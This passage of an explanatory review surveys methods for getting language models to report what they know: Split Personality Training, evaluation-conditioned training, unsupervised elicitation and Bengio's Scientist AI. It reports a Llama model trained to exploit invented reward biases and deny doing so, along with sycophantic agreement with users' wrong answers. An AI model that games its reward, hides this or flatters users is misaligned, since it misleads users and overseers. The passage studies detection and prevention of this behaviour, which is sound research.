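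The answer key also comes from a model that learned from text. Using it is reasonable for well-documented events, but if the uncensored sources share an error, a model that repeats it will score as more honest.

### A second personality

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer to the model, in the form of a small set of extra weights. These weights stay off while the model answers a user, so they can't affect the answer. The developers then switch them on and prompt the model to review its own answer and end with a verdict of "pass" or "fail". The user never sees the review.

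If anyone could have written the example reviews just by reading the answers, the second personality might have learned to imitate an outside reader, making it something like a human simulator. To avoid this, the researchers had the model respond to each task under both a neutral instruction and one designed to cause misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews after seeing both instructions and both responses, so it had evidence about what caused a problem that an outside reader would have lacked.

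They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. One bias favored answers that mention a country's population in parentheses, even when the figure is irrelevant.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before split personality training | 0% | 100% |
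| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Second personality | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Second personality, trained without reward-related examples | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The reviews often named the bias the model had exploited, which none of the training reviews had mentioned. This is strong evidence that the method can recover information that a model otherwise denies having, but weaker evidence that the second personality can tell why the model gave a particular answer. Unlike ordinary Llama, the altered model had learned what the biases were, so the second personality could have recognized a suspicious population figure just by rereading the answer. A better comparison would use a reviewer that knows about the biases but did not write the answer.

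The researchers also tried leaving the extra weights off while the model processed the original answer, so that the second personality had to work from the activations that had produced that answer. Accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer, fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. They trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four review prompts.

In other models, the method did badly at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a statistic without representing it as false. In that case, the model has no withheld knowledge for the review to reveal.

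### Describing a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues accept that developers will sometimes reward wrong answers, and try to tell the model why. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, developers write prompts that describe a better evaluator than any in the training data. The model may still simulate an evaluator, but it would be the one the developers chose to describe.

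In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, each labeled with its viewpoint. When the model was then tested with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training, it treated opposing positions even-handedly 64.8% of the time. A model trained without labels scored 49.8% and one trained with shuffled labels scored 49.4%, so the content of the labels mattered. However, the original model scored 82.0% before training on the articles, so the method made up less than half of the drop seen without labels.

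The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage that rose with *s*. In testing, the label was 0%, lower than any in training.

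The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time with the labels and 47.9% without them. This average covers nine training runs, and the model learned to use the label in six of them.

The reward formula makes this a weaker test of moving to a better evaluator. Half the time, *s* was below 1, so correcting the user already earned more than agreeing. The labeled model could learn this pattern, and the 0% label only extended it. The unlabeled model had no information about whether *s* was high or low. Since *s* averaged 1, correcting a user's mistake earned the same on average as agreeing with it, so training gave that model little incentive to improve. A harder test would be to reward agreeing more than correcting at every level in training, then check whether the model still corrected the user at 0%.

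### When nobody has the answer

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers or had a key they trusted, and they used them for more than final scoring. Cywiński and colleagues used them to choose their opening phrases, and Casademunt and colleagues tuned their methods on ten further questions. Harris and colleagues selected among saved versions of their arithmetic model by testing them with a stricter label than any in training. Someone asking a question that no person can answer would have to choose a method without such help. The experiments also can't show whether a method that works on known facts would still work where the model's judgment is better than its evaluators'.

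*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen, Zachary Ankner and colleagues, tries to avoid the need for an answer key. Their method has a model label a set of statements as true or false, and searches for labels that fit together. It looks for a high value of

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D_{-i}\big)-I(D)$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label for statement *x<sub>i</sub>*, *D*<sub>−*i*</sub> is all the other labeled statements, and α is a weight. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

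On several tasks, including *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. The *TruthfulQA* result is encouraging, although the model's training data probably included corrections of those misconceptions.

The method can only find a distinction that already stands out to the model. In one test, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance at finding that person's favorites, because nothing in the poems pointed to this preference over any other.

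Consensus creates a difficulty similar to the one Farquhar and colleagues found with contrast-consistent search. If nearly everyone believes a set of related falsehoods, the labels "people believe this" may be as predictable from one another as the labels "this is true", and contain no more contradictions. Using the words "true" and "false" should help, because the model has learned from its corpus how people use them. But people also call their mistaken beliefs true, so these words can't separate truth from consensus where the whole corpus is wrong.

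### Recording who wrote what

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues propose changing the training data instead of correcting the model afterwards. They introduced their system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI's central component mathematically and divides the system's operation into three stages.

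The first stage rewrites the training text. If a travel page gives the bridge's opening year as 1931, the rewritten text records that this page, on a certain date, gave the year as 1931. Whether the bridge opened in 1931 becomes a separate unknown with its own probability. Only direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements enter the data as facts.

In the second stage, a network learns to estimate the probability of any statement given others. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. For a record of the form "A wrote X", its proposals must include "X is true". Training therefore adjusts the probability of X itself, even if no record states X as a fact. The goal is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and all the records. If 1932 best explains both the engineer's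 papers and the travel writers' mistake, the network should favor 1932.

In the third stage, other software uses the network to estimate the risk that releasing its answer would cause certain harms, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers, so the network shouldn't learn to please evaluators.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting but don't provide a finished procedure. Such a procedure would have to identify who is speaking in a novel, a quotation or a sarcastic post. It would also need a rule for what counts as a measurement, because most measurements reach a corpus through something a person wrote. Accepting published results as facts would let in some fraudulent ones, but treating them all as claims would leave the network few facts from which to learn what "true" means. Bengio and colleagues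 would treat most sources as claims, and want the network to be less confident where the rewriting may have gone wrong.

The design would let developers ask whether X is true separately from whether people say X. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the network might still represent things internally that it can't express as statements. Friedl and colleagues think their results apply to systems like Scientist AI.

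### A story that every source repeats

Suppose every history of the bridge repeats that its engineer first sketched the design on a restaurant napkin, and no other evidence about the story survives. The engineer may have told a journalist about something that really happened, or the journalist may have made it up. Later writers copied the journalist, so the records would be the same in either case.

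An ordinary text predictor would give a probability near 1 that the next history repeats the story. Scientist AI could give a separate probability that the story is true, based on what it had learned about similar stories. If documents had later shown that 40 of 100 comparable anecdotes about engineers were true and the other 60 false, a reasonable answer would be about 40%. This is an advantage over a system that treats repetition as confirmation.

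However, the 40% is a good estimate only if stories that nobody can check are as reliable as those that somebody did check. People may find it easier to invent a story that leaves no evidence. No record could show this difference in reliability, so the answer would depend on the network's initial assumptions. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument concerns how closely the network approaches the Bayesian posterior, which may itself be mistaken.

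The network might also mistakenly learn that "X is true" means "X is generally accepted". That meaning could explain what people write at least as well as the correct one, and better wherever most people are wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a mistaken meaning would fit the evidence as a whole less well, since the evidence includes measurements and proofs. Their argument should work for subjects where the data include measurements that contradict popular belief. The correct meaning would then have to carry over to subjects with no measurements. They assume it would, reasoning that language uses the same words in the same way across topics.

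They suggest testing such assumptions by comparing a network's answers about whether X is true with its answers about what people say. Researchers could use popular errors that measurements later exposed, leaving the measurements out of the training data but keeping other evidence against the errors. For the napkin story, the comparison could show that the network gives two different answers, but not whether 40% is the right probability.
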